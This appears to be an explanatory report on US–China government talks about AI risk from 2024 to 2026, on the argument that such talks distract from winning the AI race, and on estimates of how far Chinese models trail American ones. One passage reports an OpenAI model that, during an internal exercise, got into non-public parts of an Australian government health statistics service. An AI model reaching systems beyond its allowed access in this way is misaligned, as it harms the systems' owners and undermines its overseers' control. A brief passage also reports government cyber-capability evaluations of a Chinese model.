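# The argument that engaging China distracts from winning the AI race

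## US–China talks on AI from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

The governments of the United States and China have held talks on the risks of artificial intelligence since May 2024, with one long interruption. Both governments acknowledge that AI carries dangers, while companies in both countries compete to make it more capable. The talks have been few, and have so far produced more statements and plans than working arrangements. Some Americans who think their country must win the AI race argue that these talks do more harm than good, and would rather put the effort into getting further ahead. The strength of that argument depends partly on what the talks have covered and produced.

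The race is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train and run them on large amounts of compute, or computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best of those chips. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has used export controls to limit Chinese access to advanced AI chips, the equipment for making them and, increasingly, chips that Chinese firms rent remotely in other countries. In November 2026 the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers could get under licence was the H200, Nvidia's second tier, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

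Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between governments. Track II talks are between people who hold no government office, such as academics, former officials, and staff of companies and think tanks. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing, for example, have run a Track II dialogue on AI and security since 2019. Track 1.5 talks mix outside experts with serving officials who attend in a private capacity. "Engagement" covers all of these, including informal meetings of researchers. Only Track I talks can commit a government to anything, and there have been few of them.

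### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The official talks go back to November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should discuss AI. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) described concern and hope about the technology on both sides. Biden's officials also regarded an open line on AI risk as part of "responsibly managing competition", their phrase for pursuing the rivalry while keeping it under control. Chinese officials wanted to raise a grievance about chips and to press for the United Nations to lead on the global governance of AI, an arrangement that could sideline the United States.

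American and Chinese envoys met behind closed doors in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House's National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese one. Each government published a summary the next day. The American side said the two countries had discussed their approaches to AI safety and risk management, and that it had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". A spokesperson declined to give details of the misuse. The Foreign Ministry said its delegation had taken "a stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure". Both governments called the discussion constructive and acknowledged that AI brings risks as well as opportunities.

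Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met again in Lima and affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This remains the two governments' clearest joint statement on AI. A newsletter on AI safety in China, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, credits the Geneva meeting with producing it. The commitment covers only the decision to launch, and leaves open how much AI either military may build into the warning and communication systems that inform that decision. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua, considers a total ban on AI in those systems unrealistic. He has proposed that the two governments extend the statement into detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risk, but they have not done so.

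The two governments also did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks. Neither delegation had left with a joint project that would have required one, and the sharpest lines in both summaries were complaints about the other side. Donald Trump took office in January 2025 and spent much of that year escalating a trade war with China. According to the newsletter, direct government talks on AI safety were frozen for two years. In the meantime, people outside government kept raising the subject. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of the Track I dialogue. A month later, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference.

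### The restart in Beijing and New York

After Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but it gave no details of scope or format. Bessent ranked future talks on "AI protocols" among the three most important results of the visit, alongside trade and investment. He said the talks were meant to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, which would include criminals and terrorists.

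The Chinese side hinted at a wider agenda. Shortly before the summit, Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. Academics close to policy circles, who did not speak for the government, were more specific. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua thought a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommended narrow technical work: exchanges on how to evaluate models for safety, exercises built around AI accidents, and a way to communicate about incidents, since one side might mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wanted exchanges on incident reporting and testing, provided they were reciprocal. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had drawn up alone.

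Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about eighteen. He met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on the weekend of 19–20 September, a few days before Xi was to arrive in Washington. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes him as wanting more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the ...". The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed AI issues.

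In 2024, the National Security Council and the two foreign ministries handled AI as a security matter and gave it a separate meeting in Geneva. The US Treasury and a Chinese vice premier handled it in 2026 as part of a trade negotiation. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry spokesperson described the New York session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism. The mechanism was then in its eighth round, which also covered tariff cuts and the extension of a trade truce.

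### The Washington summit and the incident channel

Before meeting Xi at the White House on 24 September, Trump said he expected no moves towards guardrails on AI, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). He wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and said China did too. Li and Yan's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the official Chinese account of the meeting, however, reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should draw on their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other. Xi also said that they could continue their AI dialogue and work together to prevent misuse, and that human beings must keep control of the technology. According to the same account, Trump replied that AI bears on the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

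Each government published its own few-sentence account of what they agreed, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both. The governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The two texts differ mainly in vocabulary. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", so the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and reported that both leaders had adopted the new name. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

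The incident channel is the most concrete product of the talks so far, and some commentators have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Bessent said in November that it should let either government alert the other swiftly and directly to a serious incident involving its own models. Few other terms are public. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what kind of notice one side would owe the other. Seven weeks after that article, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published on 17 November, reported that the governments had still not said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

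In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached records about individual patients. The published terms do not settle whether American officials would have to report an event like this, which involved an American model and a foreign government's computers but no apparent harm to China. Christopher LaRoche, whose article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* EconoTimes cited, worries that even after a call, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack if the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and some common idea of how to respond.

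The September summit also covered military crisis communication. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported the Chinese Foreign Ministry's announcement that the two sides would sign a memorandum of understanding on preventing and managing crises between their armed forces. The memorandum concerns the militaries in general and is separate from the AI channel. Two days after Xi's return, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson confirmed that China was willing to keep exchanging views through the AI dialogue and repeated its position that the United Nations should be central to AI governance, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

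### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next round to include exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. China's public description of the dialogue did not include this list of topics.

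Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit and three days after the Commerce Department had tightened its chip rules again. Trump then told NBC that they both thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails" for AI. Several headlines reported this as an agreement, but the phrase has no public definition. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes Trump as saying "we didn't get into the definition". On the same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI.

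Bessent made a somewhat more definite claim on 20 November, telling the business channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. At one point he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes; at another, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover little beyond the start of a campaign. A week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. In their reported remarks to NBC and CNBC, neither Trump nor Bessent equated the military pledge with the guardrails, so it would be a guess to define one by the other.

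The official Chinese account of the meeting includes neither item. In Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Xi urges the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. He had said something similar in September, and the account does not present his appeal as a joint commitment or mention armed forces in connection with it. Trump is described as wanting more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". According to the Chinese account, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", as Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) translates the phrase. Neither version of the readout gives AI a defined place in that plan.

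It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date for it separate from the summit. Bessent and He Lifeng, who had led the September session, may have discussed AI at the summit, since Bessent travelled to China for it and He sat in on it. But neither the Chinese readout nor Bessent's account on CNBC mentions a separate session, let alone one at which specialists compared methods for testing models. By contrast, when the new US–China Board of Trade first met, by video link on 13 November, the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced the meeting within a week, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

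### What is agreed and what is not

Both governments have confirmed in published statements that they will hold a dialogue on AI and set up an incident channel. Both presidents also agreed to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, though the United States now has a different president. The pledge on human involvement in military operations and the "minimum guardrails" are known only from American accounts.

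The commitments on AI are not binding and exist only as leaders' statements, a White House fact sheet, a Chinese government summary and remarks to television interviewers. No treaty text has appeared, nor any provision for one side to check what the other is doing. The two governments have not agreed on a common safety test, a definition of a dangerous model, or any limit on the training or release of frontier models. Bessent said that competition would continue and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

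Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, the issues left for Miami after Shenzhen were the final form of the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027. The report listed no decision on AI.

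## The argument that talks are a distraction, and who makes it

The objection to these talks comes mostly from race-to-win advocates, people who hold that staying or getting far ahead of China in AI should be the first aim of American AI policy. Few of them have written it out in full. Its parts lie scattered across congressional testimony, opinion columns and remarks to reporters, and together they make an argument with four premises:

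1. AI is a race, and the prize for winning it is very large.
2. The United States can get a decisive lead, meaning one so large that China could not threaten American security or catch up in time to matter. Such a lead would protect Americans without any help from Beijing.
3. Talks cost the United States some of that lead. They signal weakness, invite pressure to slow down, use up officials' attention, muddle export controls and leak technology.
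4. Talks bring little in return, because Beijing will not bargain in good faith.

If all four are true, Washington should refuse to talk to Beijing about AI risk, or should keep the talks very narrow.

### What supports each premise

Politicians of both parties accept that AI is a race with a very large prize. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on AI on 11 June 2026, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said no contest mattered more for America's future than beating China. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reported bipartisan support at the hearing for keeping the American lead. Two months earlier, Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, told a House committee that whoever fielded the best models on the best infrastructure would probably win "not just the AI race itself but the 21st century". The committee's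 Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, wanted "a decisive lead", according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026).

David Feith (2026) is a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. In *AI and the American Dream*, he told the Senate hearing that AI lets a state aim its power at individuals. An air force can pick out particular commanders, as Israel did on the first night of its 2025 war with Iran, and a government can follow one person through voice recordings, location data and purchases. Feith thinks the contest will decide whether this power goes to governments restrained by elections and constitutions or to governments like Beijing's. Matt Pottinger (2026), who chairs the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish think tank, had made a similar argument to a House committee in January. In *Winning the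 AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, he called AI "the pivotal technology", the one that will decide who leads in nearly all the others.

Both men hope that chips will give America a large lead. Feith expects compute to be the decisive factor. He cited estimates from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that American production in 2026 would equal about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, while China's Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. Pottinger quoted Lin Junyang, a leading AI scientist at Alibaba, who saw at most a 20% chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years. Pottinger recommended letting China's rulers "struggle to reinvent the wheel", and compared the American position to Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" missile-defence research, which alarmed the Soviet Union before the technology worked.

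These numbers are relevant to whether the United States can build a big lead, but the testimony offers little evidence on whether that lead would keep Americans safe. Feith and Pottinger describe the harm that would follow if China overtook the United States. Neither considers the dangers that would remain if the United States were ahead, such as an accident at an American laboratory. The argument against talks depends on a lead protecting Americans from these dangers too, because the talks are meant to address accidents and misuse by third parties.

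The third premise covers five drawbacks of talks. A request for talks can look like fear, and Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese commentators explained Washington's interest in the September dialogue that way. Talks can also help people who want both countries to slow down. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls for the two countries to explore this. Officials who are preparing for a meeting with Beijing have less time to pursue chip smugglers, and may hesitate to tighten a chip rule the week before. Finally, an American expert who explains how to test or secure a model may teach a Chinese counterpart something about building one. Feith and Pottinger do not estimate the size of any of these drawbacks, in months of lead or otherwise.

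The Geneva meeting is the main evidence that Beijing bargains in bad faith. The American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese side sent diplomats who wanted relief from export controls. Sceptics and supporters of talks agree on this account. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, infers from it in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), where analysts favour a limited dialogue, describes the meeting in nearly the same terms. But this was only one meeting, and the nuclear statement followed six months later. It therefore seems too strong to conclude from 2024 that Beijing will not bargain in good faith, and more accurate to say that it would rather talk about chips.

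### How talks could be both empty and dangerous

Many people think the talks are useless, but race-to-win advocates need a stronger claim. Someone who expects nothing from a meeting has no reason to attend it, but also little reason to stop anyone else from going. To call the talks a harmful distraction, advocates have to claim both that the United States gains almost nothing from them and that it gives up something significant by taking part. Their argument depends mostly on the second claim.

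The complaints that talks are empty and that they are dangerous are compatible, because the first is about what China gives and the second is about what the United States gives. Suppose Washington loosens a chip rule and Beijing promises in return to test its models more carefully. Chinese companies can put the chips to work within months, but American officials have no means of checking whether the tests take place. The trade harms the United States because it has made a real concession for a promise that may be worth nothing.

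Likewise, an agreement to limit AI development restrains only the side that keeps its word if neither side can verify it. McGuire thinks any agreement limiting China's AI would be impossible to verify and that China would probably break it.

This reconciles the two complaints, but only for talks in which one side concedes something. Neither side did at Geneva, because Washington rejected the idea of trading chips for safety. Carnegie says the United States should reject such a deal in 2026 too, and can do so without giving up the dialogue. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* goes further and proposes talks with no bargaining at all. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to share research on assessing and reducing the risks of models, and this "should not be a negotiation where one side gives something up". Red lines and restrictions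 on releasing models might come later, once the two sides had built a minimum of trust.

That design addresses concessions but leaves some of the other drawbacks in place. Regular meetings of specialists take more staff time than a paragraph in a summit statement, and they could leak more as they become more technical. A meeting where diplomats read out prepared complaints may look weak and waste time, but anyone attending is very unlikely to learn how to train a model. So a critic cannot claim that the same meeting has all five drawbacks at full strength, because the emptier a set of talks seems, the less plausible it is that they leak technology.

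### How the race idea took hold in Washington

American fear of losing an AI race dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American companies used that fear. In 2017, according to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would put the country behind its Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software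 to the armed forces, cited China to argue for a bigger Pentagon AI budget, and won large contracts in those years.

The idea then became policy. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for more federal spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and the Biden administration's export controls followed in October 2022. After the release of ChatGPT that November, some of Biden's officials came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate for good. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the same belief among policymakers and think tanks, and calls the resulting view of the competition zero-sum. The first two premises of the case against talks come almost directly from this belief. If the first to reach AGI wins permanently, every month counts and the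 winner doesn't need the loser's cooperation.

Under Trump, the government still aimed to win the AI race but changed what counted as winning. Several of his advisers doubt that AGI is close, and David Sacks, his AI adviser until earlier in 2026, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Companies also used the race to argue against regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that told Californians a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's suggestions for Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

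Transformer, a publication on AI policy, is itself a critic of the race idea, and its article draws on a paper its writer co-wrote. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, paid for some of the research groups behind Biden's chip policy. A commercial motive explains why companies repeat a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The evidence on whether China is racing is mixed. Transformer points out that Beijing's main plan for spreading AI through the economy never mentions AGI. Pottinger points to Xi, who called technology "the main battleground" in 2024, and to the nearly $70 billion in chip subsidies that Beijing set aside in December 2025. Both can be right, because a government can spend heavily to catch up in chips without having a particular plan to build AGI first.

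Some of the companies have since changed their position. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on 23 September 2026 Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the United Nations Security Council for shared international rules on AI. Amodei had earlier been a leading advocate of keeping chips from China, arguing that it must not build powerful AI first. Altman told the council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

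### Who would refuse talks, and who would limit them

In May 2026, in the week of the Beijing summit, Aalok Mehta told the *Los Angeles Times* that he saw "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal discussions with China on governing AI (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Mehta directs the AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. As he understood it, policymakers think this is "a winner-takes-all race", so the United States must speed up and win it. A few days later Trump and Xi agreed to hold such discussions.

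Named people who publicly reject all talks are hard to find. Most accounts of outright refusal, like Mehta's, describe other people's views. An interviewee in The Wire China says some people in the US government insist "with total confidence" that talking is pointless because China does not care about safety, but names none of them. In a September column carried by Jewish World Review, Catherine Thorbecke called it "the prevailing assumption" that cooperation with Beijing on frontier risks is impossible, then argued for trying to cooperate.

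Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, comes close to making this argument. In late April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, to a panel at the Capitol on the dangers of AI. Rosen wrote in the Washington Examiner that asking Chinese experts how to develop AI responsibly called to mind "foxes and henhouses". He portrayed the panel as part of a Chinese campaign to stop Americans from building data centres, but Sanders had already announced his proposed moratorium on data centres in March, which weakens that claim. Rosen was also objecting to a public discussion with academics, and he did not ask Trump to keep AI off the agenda in Beijing.

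Bessent attacked the same panel. He wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Within weeks he announced government talks with China, which he went on to lead. So his complaint was about who sets the rules, and he evidently thought he could talk to Beijing without letting it set them.

The most sceptical member of Congress on record is Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. He told Semafor after the May summit that he doubted China was "a trustworthy partner", expected talks to involve theft of intellectual property, and would be "very wary", though he allowed that there was "always the possibility". James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported the administration's plan. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it but wanted details.

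A much larger group, including Trump, would talk but not sign anything binding. Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, the same week Bessent was offering China a way to report AI incidents. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has also argued against signing. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, responded to the charge that Trump might concede too much by saying the president was meeting Xi from a position of strength, according to IANS's *US: Republican senator rejects China 'sellout' charge* (2026).

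Sacks is the most telling case because he is a leading race-to-win advocate who accepts the argument's first premise but rejects its conclusion. "I consider myself to be a China hawk," he said in Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). By May 2026 he had left the White House job. In television remarks during the week of the Beijing summit, reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House AI czar says US, China could find AI common ground*, he said that the two countries might have some common interests in AI and that "it's worthwhile to explore having those conversations". He thought they could agree on cyber standards, since neither wants "rogue actors" using AI models for dangerous purposes, and he cited the 2024 nuclear statement as a precedent. He expected the results to be "a little bit limited", because each country still has to protect itself from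 the other. But he apparently sees little downside to a first conversation, and he wanted one partly "to see how the Chinese are thinking about this".

Others want both talks and more pressure. McGuire would pair a narrow dialogue on safety with the tightest possible export controls. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, said in Singapore on 30 May that he wanted both guardrails and to "maintain an advantage", and admitted to a "competing tension" between them (Mitchell, 2026, *Hegseth: US and China Agreed to Keep Talking About AI Guardrails*). Mark Beall, writing in the conservative outlet Townhall (2026), thinks the pressure has already worked. He wrote of Geneva, "It produced nothing because there was no leverage. There is now." He asked for one sentence on shared risk in a joint statement and one official on each side with the authority to work out the rest.

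The remaining group would build the lead first, and Feith and Pottinger are its obvious members. Advocates of refusing talks could borrow nearly everything they say, but neither man's statement mentions talks with Beijing about AI, either to support them or to rule them out. Feith urged the Senate to pass six bills, which would limit chip exports, align allies' rules on chipmaking equipment, restrict remote access to chips, counter smuggling, counter distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and keep Chinese tools out of subsidised American chip factories. Pottinger asked Congress to reverse the decision to sell China the H200.

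Feith did describe one episode relevant to the fear of concessions. In 2025 the Commerce Department issued an Affiliates Rule, which would have automatically extended its restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by a blacklisted one. The administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation. The two governments were holding no official talks on AI at the time, so Beijing won that concession without them. An opponent of talks could reply that a government that gives way so easily should not open another channel for concessions.

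Several hawks make a broader complaint about Trump's China policy. Ely Ratner, who was an assistant secretary of defence under Biden, warns in *Trump's strategy of accommodation with China is a historic mistake* (2026) against "betting that backing off will produce reciprocal restraint". Michael Sobolik, in an essay for the Hudson Institute, calls platitudes "a feeble substitute for policy". After the May summit, FDD judged in *U.S.-China Summit Underlines Stalemate Between Washington and Beijing* (2026) that Xi had mostly wanted certainty on trade and no new punitive measures. All three support the fourth premise, but they concern restraint in general, and talks about AI accidents need not involve restraint.

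Politics may partly explain why Republican hawks have been quiet. The Atlantic's *Donald Trump's Nixon Moment That Wasn't* argues that they would have savaged a Democratic president for the same approach to China, and that they are "largely silent" because Trump has cowed them. They may also not mind an exchange of views that has led to nothing binding. A proposal with real limits would better distinguish these explanations. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* describes such a proposal, in which Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, and 16 other senators ask for a formal agreement with China on the development, testing and use of frontier models. An agreement on development could bind American laboratories, which nothing that Trump and Xi have announced so far would do.

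## What winning means and how far ahead the United States is

Americans who speak of winning the AI race have at least five prizes in mind:

- building the first model with some particular ability, usually AGI or the ability to do AI research without human help
- owning the largest share of the world's compute
- gaining a military or intelligence advantage, for example in cyberattacks
- supplying the models and chips that other countries use, which is roughly what Sacks meant by a world running on American technology
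- putting AI to work across the economy, in factories, hospitals and offices

A country can lead on one of these and trail on another. On 16 July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run or modify them. The Decoder reported that K3 was the first Chinese model to top a ranking based on which model's web-page code people prefer. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 cost about 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, K3 got about 39% right, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic got close to 90%. Moonshot therefore had a strong product to sell abroad but a much weaker claim to be ahead in the race to AGI.

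Stanford University's annual AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), put the best American and Chinese models only 2.7% apart. The United States had more leading models (50 to 30) and more private investment, at $285.9 billion, while China led in scientific publications and robots. China is also building power stations on a vast scale, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) refers to electricity in its title.

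### How many months

Most estimates of the lead are in months. An analyst takes a Chinese model, finds the first equally capable American model, and counts the time between their releases. Judging whether two models are equally capable is the difficult part.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, compares models using a method from school examinations, with models as the students and test tasks as the questions. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half when capability and difficulty match. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tasks, giving equal weight to five fields: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

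In April 2026, CAISI (2026) used this method on DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it about eight months behind, performing about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of only about two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and kept private, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Developers can choose which public results to advertise, and public questions can end up in training data. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, so its figure deserves more trust than DeepSeek's.

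McGuire also wrote in May that China was eight months behind, a figure he may well have taken from CAISI. That is consistent with the longer record from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with a range of four to 14.

After Moonshot announced K3, Axios wrote that America's commanding lead was "gone". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* says that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations has described the race as a dead heat. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine.

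In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) measured K3's lag on two indexes. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. K3 is good at short coding problems and at agent tasks, in which a model uses tools to carry out a job, and these make up 58% of the first index. Epoch AI's index gives more weight to tests that separate strong models from weaker ones, including the mathematics that was hard for K3.

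The gap was wider for cyberattacks than the headlines suggested. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government institutes tested models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models ran code of their choosing in an average of 20 cases, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

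The newest measurement is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), published on 3 December. Raschka used another Artificial Analysis index, which puts old and new models on one scale, and found that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1 came out.

| Who measured | Chinese model | Time behind American models |
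|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months on one index, 4.4 to 5.3 on another |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

### Why the estimates disagree

Estimates of the lead depend most on when they were made. McGuire wrote before K3 was released, and Fedasiuk was reacting to it. The lag also grows by one day every day between Chinese releases, which is why Raschka could report both 64 and 93 days for the same model. Sacks has put the lead at three to six months, and most measurements since K3 fall within that range or just below it.

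Rankings can also move without any change in the models. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. That score supported calling the race a dead heat, but it lasted less than six weeks. By early December it was about 46 or 47, and the model trailed the leaders by 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Artificial Analysis changes the tests in this index from one version to the next, which probably explains the lower score.

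The lag also varies by field. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese model from June 2026 matched an American one from December 2025 overall, a lag of six months, but matched one from February 2026 on cyber tasks, a lag of four months. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

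These figures all show how long ago American companies released a model as good as today's best Chinese one. An American planner may care more about how long China will need to match today's best American model. In July, scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would need until about March 2027 to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced to a limited group of users in April 2026. That forecast, a lag of 11 months, may have overestimated the lag. By November, K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on Raschka's index. Fable 5 came out in June, and scaling01 rated it almost level with Mythos Preview. The two analysts used different indexes, so this is only a rough check.

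American companies may also be further ahead than public comparisons show. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, and Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models. Chinese companies can hold models back too, but they have less reason to if they are trying to prove they have caught up.

Some observers expect the gap to widen. In late November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, forecast that the American lead would grow from between three and six months to nine months, because Washington and American laboratories had moved against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in the same month. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gave nine months as the upper end. A Chinese model trained entirely under the new restrictions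 would be a better test than these forecasts of whether controls can widen the lead.

### Shares of compute

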